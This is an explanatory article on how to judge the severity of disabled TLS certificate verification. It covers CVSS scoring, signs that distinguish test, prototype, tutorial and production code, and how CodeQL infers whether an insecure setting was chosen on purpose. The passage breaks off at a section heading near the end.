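# Inferring whether code is live and whether an insecure setting is deliberate when judging security severity

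## Why does the same line of code deserve a different warning in different places?

Security severity is a judgement of how much harm a flaw in software could do in the place where the software runs. The same dangerous setting can appear in a test on one laptop and in the service that takes a shop's payments. Human reviewers have always had to judge severity, and coding assistants, the language-model tools that read, write and correct programs, now do so too. An assistant often sees only one file or a few lines pasted into a chat, and may have no way to tell whether the code is a test or a live service.

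The setting that turns off TLS certificate verification is a good example. Verification lets a client (the program that opens a connection) confirm that it has reached the intended server. Developers often turn it off, sometimes for decent reasons.

### What the check does

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol behind every web address that begins with "https". It encrypts traffic between client and server and lets the client verify the server's identity. To prove its identity, the server needs a certificate, a small file that links a host name such as api.example.com to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate to vouch for that link.

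When the client connects, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The client then checks that an authority it already trusts signed the certificate, either directly or through intermediate certificates. It also checks that the certificate has not expired and that it names the host the client asked for. If a check fails, the client closes the connection before it sends anything confidential.

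Without certificate verification, the client still encrypts its traffic, but it does so for whoever answers. This allows a man-in-the-middle attack. An attacker who gets onto the network path between the client and the server can answer in the server's place with a certificate he made himself. The client accepts it and sets up an encrypted connection with him. He then opens a second connection to the real server and relays the traffic, which he can read and change. Both connections work, so neither party has much reason to suspect anything.

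An attacker needs some effort to get onto the network path, but the methods are well known. Debian's *CVE-2026-25060*, a public record of one such flaw, lists rogue Wi-Fi access points, compromised network equipment and ARP spoofing. In ARP spoofing, an attacker on a local network sends false address messages so that other machines route their traffic through the attacker's machine.

In Python, a developer using the Requests library turns off the certificate check by adding `verify=False` to a call. In Go, the developer sets `InsecureSkipVerify: true` in the TLS configuration. GitHub's *Disabled TLS certificate check* explains that a Go client with this setting accepts any certificate and any host name in it. The page documents a rule in CodeQL, a static analyser, which is a program that looks for flaws in source code without running it.

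### One line in four places

Take this line of Python, which sends an order to a server:

```python
requests.post(url, json=order, headers=auth, verify=False)
```

Suppose first that the line is in a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of a program. The test starts a temporary server on the developer's laptop, with a certificate that no authority has signed, and sends it a made-up order. This puts nobody at risk, because the traffic never leaves the laptop, and an attacker who could intercept it would already control the laptop and would find nothing valuable in the order.

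The same line might appear in a weekend prototype that a developer is running in a café, where `auth` holds her own key to a real online service. Someone on the café's Wi-Fi could take the key and run up charges on her account. If she has loaded a friend's address book for a demonstration, the friend is exposed too. The harm is real but limited to a few people, most of whom know about the project.

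In a forum answer that shows someone how to get rid of a certificate error, the line does no direct harm, because the post is not a running program. But readers may paste the line into their own programs and put those programs' users at risk. The person who wrote the answer can't know who those users are or how many there are.

In the last example, the line is in a payment client, the program a shop uses to send orders to its payment provider. An attacker on the network path can read the customers' payment details and the key that identifies the shop. The attacker can also raise an amount, change the payee, or send back a forged confirmation for an unpaid order. This harms both the customers and the shop, possibly for months, since payments keep working.

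### What the line leaves open

Three facts separate these cases, and none can be determined from `verify=False` alone. The first is deployment status, meaning where and for whom the code runs. It may be a test, a prototype, a tutorial snippet or a production service, which is a running system that real users and their data depend on. The second is intent, meaning whether the author chose the insecure setting knowingly, and why. The third is whether the data is real.

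You often can't infer whether an insecure setting is deliberate, or whether the data is real, from whether the code is in a test or in production. A unit test may contain a working key that someone copied from the live system because the fake one kept failing, and that test deserves a serious warning. A production service may fetch only public weather readings over an unverified connection. Interception would reveal little, although forged readings could still mislead anyone who relies on them.

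Whether an insecure setting is deliberate also doesn't determine how dangerous it is, and confusing the two is the mistake that matters most for an assistant. The table shows each combination of intent and deployment status, and assumes that live code handles real data.

| | Not live | Live (production) |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A test talks to a local server whose certificate no authority signed. Little or no harm. | An engineer turns the check off to get past an expired certificate. Customers are exposed until someone turns it back on. |
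| **Accidental** | A developer pastes the setting into a prototype along with other code. Little harm now, more if the prototype grows up. | A debugging setting survives into the release. Customers are exposed and nobody on the team knows. |

The harm varies mostly between columns. An attacker on the path to the payment provider gains just as much from an insecure setting whether the engineer chose it or forgot it. The rows differ in what is useful to tell her. If she forgot the setting, she needs to know it is there, but if she chose it, she needs either a reason to think it is riskier than she supposed or a better way to solve the original problem.

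There is usually a better way to fix a certificate error than disabling verification. Developers often set the Go field that disables it to avoid these errors during testing, according to Datadog's *Ensure TLS verification*, the documentation for a rule in the company's code analyser. It recommends finding out why the client rejects the certificate, then renewing an expired one, correcting a mismatched host name, or configuring the client to trust that particular self-signed certificate. Each of these fixes removes the error while keeping verification on. Deliberately disabling verification in live code is safe only when something else verifies the server, such as a different authentication method.

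The flaw in Debian's record was a dangerous setting in software that people were using. Before version 4.1.10, OpenList, a file-listing program that connects to outside storage services, set `TlsInsecureSkipVerify` to true by default, which disabled certificate verification for all its storage traffic. A named option with a default value looks much more like a deliberate choice than a slip, though perhaps nobody weighed the risk. Either way, an attacker on the network path could read and alter what users stored.

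### Putting numbers on it

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, is a standard way for security teams to express severity, and it handles part of this problem. FIRST is a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. CVSS, now in version 4.0, turns a description of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical.

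The base score covers how an attacker reaches the flaw and what they gain from it, which stay constant wherever the software runs. It assumes a reasonable worst case across deployments. Threat metrics then adjust the score for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics adjust it for a particular installation. The organisation that makes the software normally supplies the base score. The organisation that runs it is supposed to supply the rest, because only it knows where the software is installed and what protects it.

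For disabled verification, a reasonable base description is this one:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

The attack comes over a network (AV:N), has no built-in defence to get around (AC:L) and needs no account on the system (PR:N). Two values reflect the attacker's need to be on the network path, which FIRST's specification gives as an example of attack requirements being "present" (AT:P) and of passive user interaction (UI:P). The user only has to run an application that sends traffic over a compromised network. VC, VI and VA record high impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system itself, and the last three values leave out harm to other systems. A payment client that acts on forged replies can stop working, though a reviewer could dispute the availability rating.

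Version 4.0 bases its scores on a lookup table rather than a simple sum. FIRST sorted some 15 million possible descriptions into 270 groups of similar severity, had experts compare the groups, and gave each group a score. The most severe descriptions in a group receive that score and the others receive slightly less. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw that lets a remote attacker take full control of a network device, with no conditions attached, which scores 9.3. A firewall in front of the device lowers the score to 8.7, and adding an intrusion prevention system lowers it to 7.7. Under the specification's grouping rules, the description of disabled verification above is also at the top of the same group as that last case, so its base score is 7.7, or High. It differs from the 9.3 flaw only in the two values for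 being on the path, so that requirement lowers the score by 1.6 points.

As a rough check, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25060* (2026) lists the OpenList flaw at 8.1 under the older version 3.1, also with high impact on all three counts. The two versions calculate scores differently, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but both fall in the High band.

For the payment client, the first of the four places, an analyst would rate the need for confidentiality, integrity and availability as High. These are also the default values in CVSS, so the score stays at 7.7. In effect, the base score is already the score for something like the payment client.

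The prototype in the café faces the same attack, so the values for how the attacker gets in don't change. But the loss would have only a limited effect on the people concerned, which is how FIRST defines a Low requirement. Setting all three requirements to Low moves the flaw to a less severe group and lowers the score below 7.7.

In the unit test, the analyst can go further and override the impact values. An invented order on a throwaway server gives an attacker nothing worth reading or corrupting, so every impact becomes None, and the flaw scores 0.0, which the scale also rates as None.

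The tutorial answer has no specific installation to adjust the severity for. Its author is like a software vendor who, according to FIRST's guide, may not know how customers deploy the product and so publishes only a base score. In the guide's example, the same vulnerable device could be in a high-security government facility or provide public Wi-Fi at a music festival. A tutorial's readers may work in settings at least that varied.

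The same line can therefore score from 0.0 to 7.7 with no change to its text, so a base score alone makes a poor warning. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US National Vulnerability Database, called organisations' reliance on base metrics alone "simply incorrect". But adjusting the score takes knowledge that a coding assistant may lack. FIRST's guide recommends that analysts validate a protection before lowering a score because of it, and a file that only looks like a test is weaker evidence than a firewall that somebody has checked.

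CVSS has no metric for intent, which seems right because it takes the attacker's point of view. It also has no metric for how confident the assessor is about the flaw or its context, so an assistant has to track that separately. The assistant can be almost certain that `verify=False` disables the check and have no idea whether the check matters there.

### Why the tools disagree

Makers of static analysers have not agreed on how severe it is to set `InsecureSkipVerify` to true in Go. GitHub gives its rule for this flaw a security severity of 7.5, which would be High on the CVSS scale. Datadog labels its rule "Info", while Xygeni labels its rule, *Insecure SSL*, "critical". Datadog and Xygeni print nearly the same sample code, a short main function that turns the setting on.

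The companies' written advice differs far less than their severity labels. GitHub tells developers not to use the setting except in tests. Datadog is perhaps stricter, saying that the field must never be true in live systems. Xygeni says such code is useful for quick testing but warns of serious vulnerabilities if it stays in production. All three companies think that whether the setting is acceptable depends on where the code runs, yet each gives its rule one fixed label.

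The assumptions behind each label are partly guesswork. GitHub's 7.5 makes sense as a rating for production code, since GitHub writes in its documentation that the same example is acceptable in a test. The number is close to the 7.7 worked out above, but GitHub doesn't show on the rule's page how it was derived, and the closeness may be chance. Xygeni's "critical" also fits production code, but its rule covers outdated protocol versions and disabled checks for revoked certificates as well as skipped verification, so the label may describe the whole group. Datadog's "Info" is the hardest to reconcile with its own text. Perhaps the company expects most hits to come from test code, which it mentions in the description, but it doesn't give that as a reason.

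Even a single company can label matching rules differently. GitHub's CodeQL rule for JavaScript, *Disabling certificate validation*, has the same security severity as the matching Go rule, 7.5, but GitHub classes the JavaScript findings as errors and the Go findings as warnings. It also rates the JavaScript rule's precision as "very high" and the Go rule's as "high". Precision describes how often a rule's findings are correct, so it measures confidence rather than harm.

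Suppose the shop had written its payment client in Go, with `InsecureSkipVerify` set to true. Of Datadog's and Xygeni's analysers, one would label the setting minor and the other would label it urgent. A Go unit test with the same setting would get the same two labels if neither tool filtered out test files. An assistant that repeats such a label as its own verdict also repeats an assumption about where the code runs, which the toolmaker made before anyone wrote the code.

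## Which signs show whether code is a test, a prototype, a tutorial or a running service?

To judge whether code is live, an assistant has to look for signs of where it runs. Some signs are naming evidence, which comes from file paths, identifiers and comments. Nothing enforces these names, so a developer can put the payment client in a folder called `test`. Other signs are build evidence, which shows what the tools compile, package or deploy. If the compiler leaves a file out of a program, a flaw in that file can't harm the program's users, whatever the file is called.

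Some tools treat a file differently depending on its name. A naming pattern can be a firm rule in one language and only a convention in another, so the assistant has to know which it is before deciding how much weight to give the name.

### Tests

Go has one of the firmest rules for identifying tests, which developers put in files whose names end in `_test.go`. The ordinary build skips these files and the `go test` command includes them, according to the documentation in Go 101's *package testing*. Go's developers keep an automatic check that the build command refuses a package that contains only test files. According to a comment on Go's issue tracker, a package that imports another never gets the definitions in the imported package's test files, even while `go test` is running.

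Go leaves files whose names end in `_test.go` out of ordinary builds, so `InsecureSkipVerify: true` in `client_test.go` can't get into the shop's payment service unless somebody moves, renames or copies the file.

A folder called `test` has no such effect in Go. Suppose the shop's repository (the store of its code and the code's history) has this file at `test/client.go`:

```go
package test

import (
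	"crypto/tls"
	"net/http"
)

func NewClient() *http.Client {
	return &http.Client{Transport: &http.Transport{
		TLSClientConfig: &tls.Config{InsecureSkipVerify: true},
	}}
}
```

The file's name doesn't end in `_test.go`, so Go compiles it like any other. A live module can import the package and call `test.NewClient()`, which makes the payment service run with verification off. Go ignores folders named `testdata`, according to its help text, but this folder is named `test`.

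Go developers have to put a test helper in an ordinary file if the tests of several packages need it, because a package can't import code from another package's `_test.go` files. One developer asked on Go's issue tracker for a build tag that would include a file only during testing, so that related packages could share such code.

Static analysers also have trouble classifying these helpers. In Go's *proposal* to identify test-only packages, a developer wrote that checking for the `_test.go` ending works "for the most part" but fails for libraries that only tests may use. Another contributor replied that being test-only is "purely a property of the build system". If that is right, an analyser or an assistant that reads only the source text of `test/client.go` can't determine whether it is test-only.

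In Maven, a build tool for Java, code in `src/main/java` goes into the main artifact (the packaged program or library) and test code belongs in `src/test/java`, according to Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Standard Directory Layout*. The tutorial site Baeldung adds that nothing under `src/test` becomes part of the artifact.

Maven also has a "test" scope for dependencies, the outside libraries that a project uses. According to Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism*, a library with this scope is available only while Maven compiles and runs tests. If a project lists the test framework JUnit with test scope only, a file in `src/main` that imports it won't compile. Importing a test framework is therefore some evidence that a file is test code.

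Maven's rule has exceptions, though. A project can choose different folders in its configuration file, `pom.xml`. Apache Maven's *Guide to using attached tests* also describes how a team can package its test classes as a "test JAR" and publish it for other projects. In the guide's example, the project that uses the test JAR gives it test scope. If a developer leaves out the scope, Maven uses its default, `compile`, and the test classes become available to the live program.

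Python has no comparable rule. A file that imports pytest, a common test framework, and defines functions whose names begin with `test_` is very probably a test. But a live module can still import from it, so the pytest import is a good sign that the file is a test and a weaker sign that no live code uses it.

The address in the code is another common sign. `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` refer to the machine the program runs on, so the traffic never leaves it. But in a line like `os.getenv("API_URL", "https://localhost:8443")`, localhost is only the fallback, and the live system probably sets `API_URL` to something else. Some live services also connect to localhost by design, because a proxy on the same machine forwards their traffic.

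### Debug guards

Developers often put an insecure setting behind a condition such as `if DEBUG:`, which suggests that they wanted it only during development. The condition protects users only if `DEBUG` is off in production, and the value often comes from an environment variable or a configuration file that the assistant hasn't seen. An engineer who turns on debugging to investigate a live fault may also enable the insecure setting without noticing.

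Android offers a guard that the system itself enforces. A developer who wants to test an app against a local server can list extra certificate authorities in the app's network security file, inside a `debug-overrides` block:

```xml
<debug-overrides>
    <trust-anchors>
        <certificates src="@raw/laptop_ca"/>
    </trust-anchors>
</debug-overrides>
```

According to Android Developers' *Network security configuration*, Android trusts these authorities only when the app's `android:debuggable` flag is true, and ignores the block when the flag is false. Build tools normally set the flag to true for non-release builds. App stores don't accept apps with the flag on, which is why Google's documentation recommends this method as safer than the usual conditional code. The block leaves verification on, since it only adds to the app's list of trusted authorities.

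If a developer moves the same `<trust-anchors>` lines into `base-config`, they apply to the released app as well. Someone who pastes only the `<certificates>` line into a chat leaves out the surrounding block, which determines whether customers are exposed.

The debug flag is an unreliable sign of a development build. GitHub's *Android debuggable attribute enabled* describes a CodeQL rule that looks for the flag because developers should turn it off for production. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has a similar rule, *DRD10-X. Do not release apps that are debuggable*, which demonstrates the danger by reading a password and an account number from a debuggable app's private files. An assistant that finds `android:debuggable="true"` may therefore be looking at a harmless development build or at a second flaw. It can usually tell which from the command that builds the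 release.

### Prototypes

Few signs are unique to prototypes. Typical ones are a folder named `experimental` or `poc` (for "proof of concept"), addresses written directly into the code, `print` calls where a service would keep logs, and a single author with a few days of commits. Error handling is usually minimal, perhaps a bare `except: pass` that ignores every error.

Thin error handling is poor evidence that code isn't in production, though. Many companies depend on ugly, hastily written scripts that run every night. Careful error handling is probably weaker evidence of production than it used to be, because a coding assistant can add retries, timeouts and logs to a weekend project in a minute.

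Prototypes are harder to classify because one can become a production service without any change to its code. This happens, for example, when a developer gives her first customer the link, and the repository may contain no record of it.

Live programs can also depend on experimental code. Aspect's *Preventing production code depending on experiments* warns that this happens easily in a monorepo, a single repository that holds many of a company's projects. A service may depend on a library that depends on an experiment, and the service's developers may never have opened the experiment's folder.

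Aspect's remedy uses Bazel, a build tool used in many monorepos. Bazel lets developers mark a target (something it can build) as `testonly`. According to Bazel's *Common definitions*, only other `testonly` targets can then depend on it. Bazel checks this at build time throughout the dependency chain. Aspect marks everything under `/experimental` as `testonly`, so if a production service depends on an experiment, the build fails with an error message.

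Bazel's `testonly` mark is about the clearest build evidence an assistant will find for a prototype, but it can mislead whether it is present or absent. An assistant can infer little from a missing mark, because Bazel's documentation advises against marking some stand-ins for real components that teams may also need in integration tests of the programs they will release. When the mark is present, it only restricts which other targets may include the code, so someone could still run the prototype by hand against real accounts.

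### Tutorial code

Tutorial code often comes from a README or a `docs` or `examples` folder. It tends to use placeholder addresses such as api.example.com and comments that explain the language rather than the program, like "create a session object" above a line that does so. Many tutorials print one result and stop.

When a snippet in a chat is written like a tutorial, the style is better evidence of where the code came from than of where it will be used. The user may have copied it from a tutorial, including the comments, and be about to put it in a payment client.

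A Go documentation example can be both a test and a tutorial. Developers write these examples as functions with names like `ExampleReverse`, in `_test.go` files. Go's tools show them in the documentation and compile them during testing, but run only those with a comment giving the expected output. Go leaves `_test.go` files out of normal builds, so an example stays out of the project's own live program, though readers may copy it into theirs.

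### Running services

A running service usually has deployment files in addition to its source code. These may include a Dockerfile, which defines a container image that packages the program with everything it needs to run. They may also include Kubernetes files, which set how many copies run on a cluster of machines, or an automated workflow with a step called "deploy".

The contents of these files are better evidence than their presence. In a Dockerfile, `COPY . .` usually copies the whole project into the image, often including its tests, so a file can be in a production image without ever running. The `CMD` or `ENTRYPOINT` line usually names the program that starts, and the assistant can follow that program's imports to see whether they include the file with `verify=False`.

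Deployment files can also be misleading. Tutorials often include a Dockerfile so that readers can try the code, and many Compose files, which start several containers together, exist only to set up a developer's laptop. A team may also keep its deployment files in a separate repository, so an assistant that finds none has only weak evidence that the code isn't live.

Commit history, the record of who changed what and when, also helps. Numbered releases, several authors and a commit message like "fix duplicate charge reported by customer" suggest the code is in production. But some important services go years without a commit because they work, and a ten-year-old system can look a day old if its team moved the code to a new repository without the old history. A course exercise with forty students can also have a busy history.

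What the user says can outweigh most of these signs, because she may know where the code runs. "Customers are getting certificate errors" is much better evidence of production than any folder name. "It's just a test" is harder to interpret. She could mean a unit test on her laptop or a trial with ten paying customers, and she may be describing today's plan for code that a colleague will deploy next month.

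### GitHub's labels and deployment records

GitHub's code scanning service, which runs CodeQL and similar analysers on a repository, uses file paths to identify code that isn't part of the application itself. According to GitHub's *Code scanning alerts*, it labels any alert in such code "Generated" (created by the build process), "Test", "Library" (third-party code) or "Documentation". Users can't reclassify a file by hand.

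This works well for sorting a long list of alerts. But if GitHub's path rules treat `test/` as a test folder, the alert for the Go helper above would presumably be labeled "Test" even though the payment service runs the code. GitHub has no label for prototypes, so a prototype in an ordinary folder counts as application code.

Path rules also need updating, because a tool with a fixed list of folders can misclassify a widely used test folder until someone adds it. In *Consider 'src/test' test directories*, Engelen changed an open-source project's rules to recognise Maven's test folder and noted that the layout is also common outside Maven.

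In *Application Code?*, a GitHub community thread, a user asked how to separate test code from application code in CodeQL. A GitHub engineer confirmed that users couldn't configure how CodeQL marks code as one or the other. One suggestion for the user's C code was to leave the tests out of the build from which CodeQL makes its database, so that CodeQL doesn't analyze them. This method relies on what the build includes rather than on a guess from the file path.

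The label doesn't alter the severity number. According to its documentation, GitHub sets this number when it adds a security rule. Its engineers find all the published vulnerabilities (CVEs) with the same weakness types and take the 75th percentile of their CVSS scores, meaning the score that three quarters of them don't exceed. Since CVEs mostly concern software that people use, the number tends to reflect the severity of a flaw in production code. This method partly explains the 7.5 on GitHub's TLS rules.

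GitHub has more recently added records of what companies deploy. In September 2025, it began letting companies filter alerts from Dependabot, its tool for finding vulnerable dependencies, by whether a build had reached production (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts now support production context prioritization in public preview*, 2025). Two months later, it extended such filters to code scanning (GitHub, *Unified code to cloud artifact risk visibility with Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, 2025). In April 2026, it added data from the monitoring company Dynatrace about container images in Kubernetes (GitHub, *Prioritize security alerts with runtime context from Dynatrace*, 2026).

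GitHub's *Prioritize alerts in production code* describes two kinds of record. A company's systems send a storage record when they promote an artifact to a package repository approved for production. They send a deployment record when they put the artifact into a production environment. A security manager can then search for alerts like this:

`has:deployment AND runtime-risk:internet-exposed`

The search finds alerts in deployed code that is exposed to the internet. Another value of the same filter, `sensitive-data`, finds risks that involve sensitive data. A file path can't show either fact. The path stays the same when a company deploys the code or shuts the service down, whereas the records can change.

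Storage and deployment records exist only if a company has set up its systems to send them or has connected a product that does, so a missing record may mean only that nobody configured anything. A storage record is weaker evidence that code is live than a deployment record, because a company can approve a build and never run it. Both kinds describe artifacts rather than lines of code. A repository may contain a deployed service along with hundreds of tests that never run in it, so it makes sense to use the records together with the path and the build rules.

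Companies can also write down context by hand, and GitHub's *Cutting through the noise* recommends using custom repository properties for this. A property can record, for example, how sensitive a project's data is. An assistant should treat these properties more like naming evidence, because their accuracy depends on whoever last edited them.

### Combining the signs

Signs often conflict, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:1 mean that production is as likely as not, and odds of 1:20 mean one chance of production for every twenty chances against. Each new sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign turns up in production code than in other code:

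new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assistant finds `verify=False` in `tests/helpers/client.py`. All the numbers below are stipulated for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| What the assistant learns | Stipulated likelihood ratio | Odds of production | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1:1 | 50% |
| The path contains `tests` | 1/20 | 1:20 | 4.8% |
| A live module imports the file | 30 | 1.5:1 | 60% |

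The path makes production look unlikely, with a 1 in 21 chance, or odds of 1 to 20. The import multiplies those odds by 30, raising them to 1.5 to 1. The assistant should now judge the code more likely live than not, even though the path still counts against it.

The import shows for certain that the helper is live only if the module is itself live and runs the helper. The ratio of 30 allows for the chance that the module only looks live or that the program never uses the import. Further checks can remove that doubt, such as finding the module in the deployed program and a call to the helper in its normal path.

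The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. With an import ratio of 10, the final odds would be 1:2, or 33%. With the import ratio still at 30 but the path only 5 times rarer in production code than elsewhere, the odds would be 6:1, or 86%. An assistant shouldn't report "60%" to a developer as if it were a measurement. The example is more useful for showing which discoveries should change the assistant's judgment.

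A more serious error is to count the same evidence twice. A file in `tests/` named `test_client.py` that imports pytest has three signs of being a test, but these usually occur together because one decision produced all of them. Multiplying by 1/20 three times gives odds of 1:8,000, which is far too extreme. Once the assistant has seen the folder, the other two signs should change its estimate much less. The import from a live module is valuable partly because it comes from a different file, perhaps by a different author.

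### What the assistant can see

Much of this evidence is out of reach when a user pastes a few lines into a chat. The table compares three common situations.

| | What the assistant can check | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Pasted snippet** | Identifiers, comments, addresses, any imports in the snippet, and what the user writes around it | The path, the callers, the build rules and where the code will go next |
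| **Open file in an editor** | Usually the path, plus all the file's imports and the guards around the setting | Who imports the file, what the build includes, and values set elsewhere |
| **Whole repository** | Callers, build files, container files, deployment workflows and often the commit history | Whether the service is running now, settings kept outside the repository, and other repositories that use the code |

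Seeing the open file instead of only a snippet can help an assistant a lot in Go, where the file name alone may show whether the ordinary build includes the code. It helps much less in Python, because the assistant still has to find the code's callers. Even a whole repository contains plans for deployment more often than proof of it. GitHub's deployment records are meant to supply that proof.

An agent, meaning an assistant that can search files and run commands by itself, should start with the cheapest checks:

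1. Read the full path and apply the language's own build rule. In Go, `go list -f '{{ .TestGoFiles }}'` prints a package's test files, as a post on Go's tracker demonstrates. A second field, `XTestGoFiles`, covers tests that declare a separate package.
2. Search the repository for imports of the file and calls to the function. This takes one text search and would expose the shop's `test.NewClient()` at once.
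3. Open the build file and look for changed source folders, dependency scopes and `testonly` marks.
4. Find the command that starts the deployed program, usually in the Dockerfile or the deployment workflow, and see whether its imports lead to the insecure line.
5. Trace the server address and any debug flag back to where the program gets them, since the value in the code may be only a fallback.
6. Look at the file's recent commits, and at deployment records if the agent has access to them.

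The agent can often stop early. If the flaw is in a Go `_test.go` file, the first check shows that the ordinary build excludes it, and the agent only needs to look at what the test connects to and which keys it uses. If the second check finds a caller in the payment service, the word "test" in the path should no longer lower the warning's severity.

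## How can one tell whether disabled TLS verification is deliberate?

The best advice about disabled TLS verification depends on why it was disabled, and four explanations cover most cases. The developer may have added an option for users who want to connect insecurely, or replaced the standard check with another. The setting may be a temporary workaround for a self-signed certificate, which is signed by its owner instead of a certificate authority. Or someone may have copied the line to silence an error.

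### What each explanation leaves in the code

If the setting is a user-facing option, its value comes from outside the function, usually from a command-line flag or a configuration field. An assistant that traces the value back should find a default and a place where someone can turn the option on. For example, the third-party Go package *tls* (2022) has an `InsecureSkipVerify` field, which is documented in a comment as disabling certificate validation. Go booleans default to false, so verification stays on unless someone sets the field to true. A hardcoded `true` is evidence that the setting isn't a user-facing option, unless it is inside a condition that tests the option.

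A replacement check must be able to reject a server. In Go it is usually a function in the same `tls.Config` as `InsecureSkipVerify`, and in Java it is a method that throws an error or returns `false` for a bad certificate. The check can also be outside the program, such as in a local proxy that verifies the remote server. If the assistant can't find anything that would refuse a connection, it has no reason to assume a replacement exists.

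A temporary workaround tends to concern one server. The code may contain an internal host name or a staging address, and a commit message may mention a self-signed certificate. GitHub gives a safer alternative in Java, in which the program loads the self-signed certificate from a file, adds it to a key store (a list of trusted certificates) and trusts only that list. If a repository has the certificate file but its code still accepts every certificate, someone probably began replacing the workaround and did not finish.

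Copied code often disables more checks than the original problem required. In Java, `setDefaultHostnameVerifier` changes the default for all later `HttpsURLConnection` connections, though perhaps only one server caused trouble. The code may also disable checks in a library that the program never uses. If the server is a well-known public service with a valid certificate, the developer probably didn't disable verification to accept a self-signed certificate.

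The name of the setting is weak evidence of what the developer knew, because the library's makers chose it. GitHub notes in its rule for Rust that two libraries call the setting `danger_accept_invalid_certs`. A developer who typed that name has seen the word "danger", but one who pasted the code from a forum may not have read it.

The workaround and the copied line often occur together, when a developer runs into a self-signed certificate and pastes in the first code that gets past it. The assistant can then recommend trusting that one certificate without deciding which explanation fits better. But if the author only wanted an error to disappear, perhaps nobody found out why the certificate failed. It may have expired or named the wrong host, and an attacker's certificate would also have caused an error.

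### How CodeQL infers intent

CodeQL has rules for Java and Go that try not to alert developers about options they built on purpose. The Java logic is easier to follow than the Go logic because *Finding Insecure TrustManagers and Disabled Hostname Verification with CodeQL* (2023), a post by a researcher who found five vulnerabilities with such queries, explains it.

The rule concerns host name checking, which is one half of TLS verification. Suppose an attacker has a valid certificate for his own domain and presents it in place of the payment provider's. Because the name doesn't match, Java calls the program's `HostnameVerifier`, if there is one, before rejecting the certificate. A verifier that always returns `true` lets the attacker impersonate the provider, as GitHub's *Unsafe hostname verification* explains.

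CodeQL looks for such verifiers in five steps:

1. It finds every class that implements `HostnameVerifier` and whose `verify` method has only `return true` statements.
2. It traces objects of that class to the calls that install them, either for one connection or as the default.
3. It drops any trace that passes through a method whose name suggests intent. Examples are `trustAll`, `useInsecureSSL`, `setNoCertificateCheck` and any name that begins with "disable".
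4. It drops the result if a condition with a suggestive name controls the installing call. Names that contain "secure", "disable", "selfCert", "selfSign", "validat", "verif", "trust" or "ignore" all count, in capitals or not.
5. It reports whatever is left.

For the fourth step, CodeQL uses a shared library that examines variable names, parameter names and text in quotation marks, according to GitHub's *Module SecurityFlag*. The fragments can match anywhere in a name, so "verif" matches `verify` and `verification` but also `emailVerified`, which has nothing to do with TLS. The query excludes `equalsIgnoreCase`, a common Java method for comparing text, because its name contains "ignore".

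The Go rule treats `InsecureSkipVerify` similarly. *Improve performance* (Smowton, 2021), a change to CodeQL's code, lists the fragments for certificate flags as "selfcert", "selfsign", "validat", "verif" and "trust". The current Go documentation, GitHub's *Module InsecureFeatureFlag*, still describes a class of flags for optional features that are "perhaps deliberately insecure". The Java documentation, GitHub's *Module UnsafeHostnameVerificationQuery*, still includes the test from the fourth step. Neither page lists the fragments, so the exact words may have changed since these accounts were written.

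The original version of GitHub's Python rule was simpler. It looked for calls to Requests in which `verify` had a false value and made no exception for flags, so it would report `verify=False` even under `if args.insecure:`. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation* tells developers never to use the setting. GitHub rates the Python rule's precision as "medium" and the Go rule's as "high", and the missing exception may be one reason for the difference.

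### Where the names help and where they mislead

Take a Java command-line tool that the shop's engineers use to inspect servers. `AcceptAnyHost` is a verifier that always returns `true`.

```java
boolean insecure = Arrays.asList(args).contains("--insecure");
if (insecure) {
    connection.setHostnameVerifier(new AcceptAnyHost());
}
```

CodeQL drops the result in the fourth step because the variable's name contains "secure". This is a good decision because the author would learn nothing new from an alert. The scanned tool checks host names unless the person running it asks otherwise, and the option's name warns of the risk.

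The payment client has code that looks much the same:

```java
boolean verifyHost = Boolean.parseBoolean(System.getenv("VERIFY_HOST"));
if (!verifyHost) {
    connection.setHostnameVerifier(new AcceptAnyHost());
}
```

CodeQL drops this result too, by the same logic, because "VerifyHost" contains "verif". But when `VERIFY_HOST` is unset, `System.getenv` returns null and `parseBoolean` turns null into `false`, so the payment client accepts any host name. The author probably meant verification to be on by default. Replacing the first line with `boolean verifyHost = !"false".equals(System.getenv("VERIFY_HOST"));` fixes this, because verification then stays on unless someone sets the variable to `false`.

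CodeQL misses this because the fourth step checks whether a flag controls the call, but not what value the flag normally has or whether it must be true or false for the call to run. If a developer forgot the exclamation mark in the repaired version, the client would accept any host exactly when verification was supposed to be on, and CodeQL would still drop the result.

Go programs can have the same fault in another form. Go booleans default to `false`, so a program that sets `InsecureSkipVerify: !cfg.VerifyTLS` skips verification for everyone who doesn't set the `VerifyTLS` configuration field. Even a clearly named setting can be insecure by default, as OpenList's `TlsInsecureSkipVerify` was when it was on by default.

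The data-processing system Apache Beam had a related flaw, CVE-2020-1929. luchua-bc (2020), a CodeQL contributor, tested a new Java rule on Beam's code from before and after the repair. The rule found the code that trusts all certificates in both versions, because the repair stopped Beam from using that code when it shouldn't but didn't remove it. If the rule had ignored all code behind a flag that suggests the setting is deliberate, it might have reported neither version. Either way, an assistant has to read the condition that controls when the code is used to tell the broken version from the repaired one.

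CodeQL can also fail to raise an alert for reasons unrelated to intent. In *Java*, an issue on CodeQL's tracker, ebickle reported that CodeQL didn't detect code that trusts self-signed certificates through Apache HttpComponents, a popular Java library for web requests. So an assistant shouldn't treat a missing alert as a sign that someone judged the setting acceptable. It should find the flag's default, then check the start command and the deployment files for anything that changes it.

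### When another check takes over in Go

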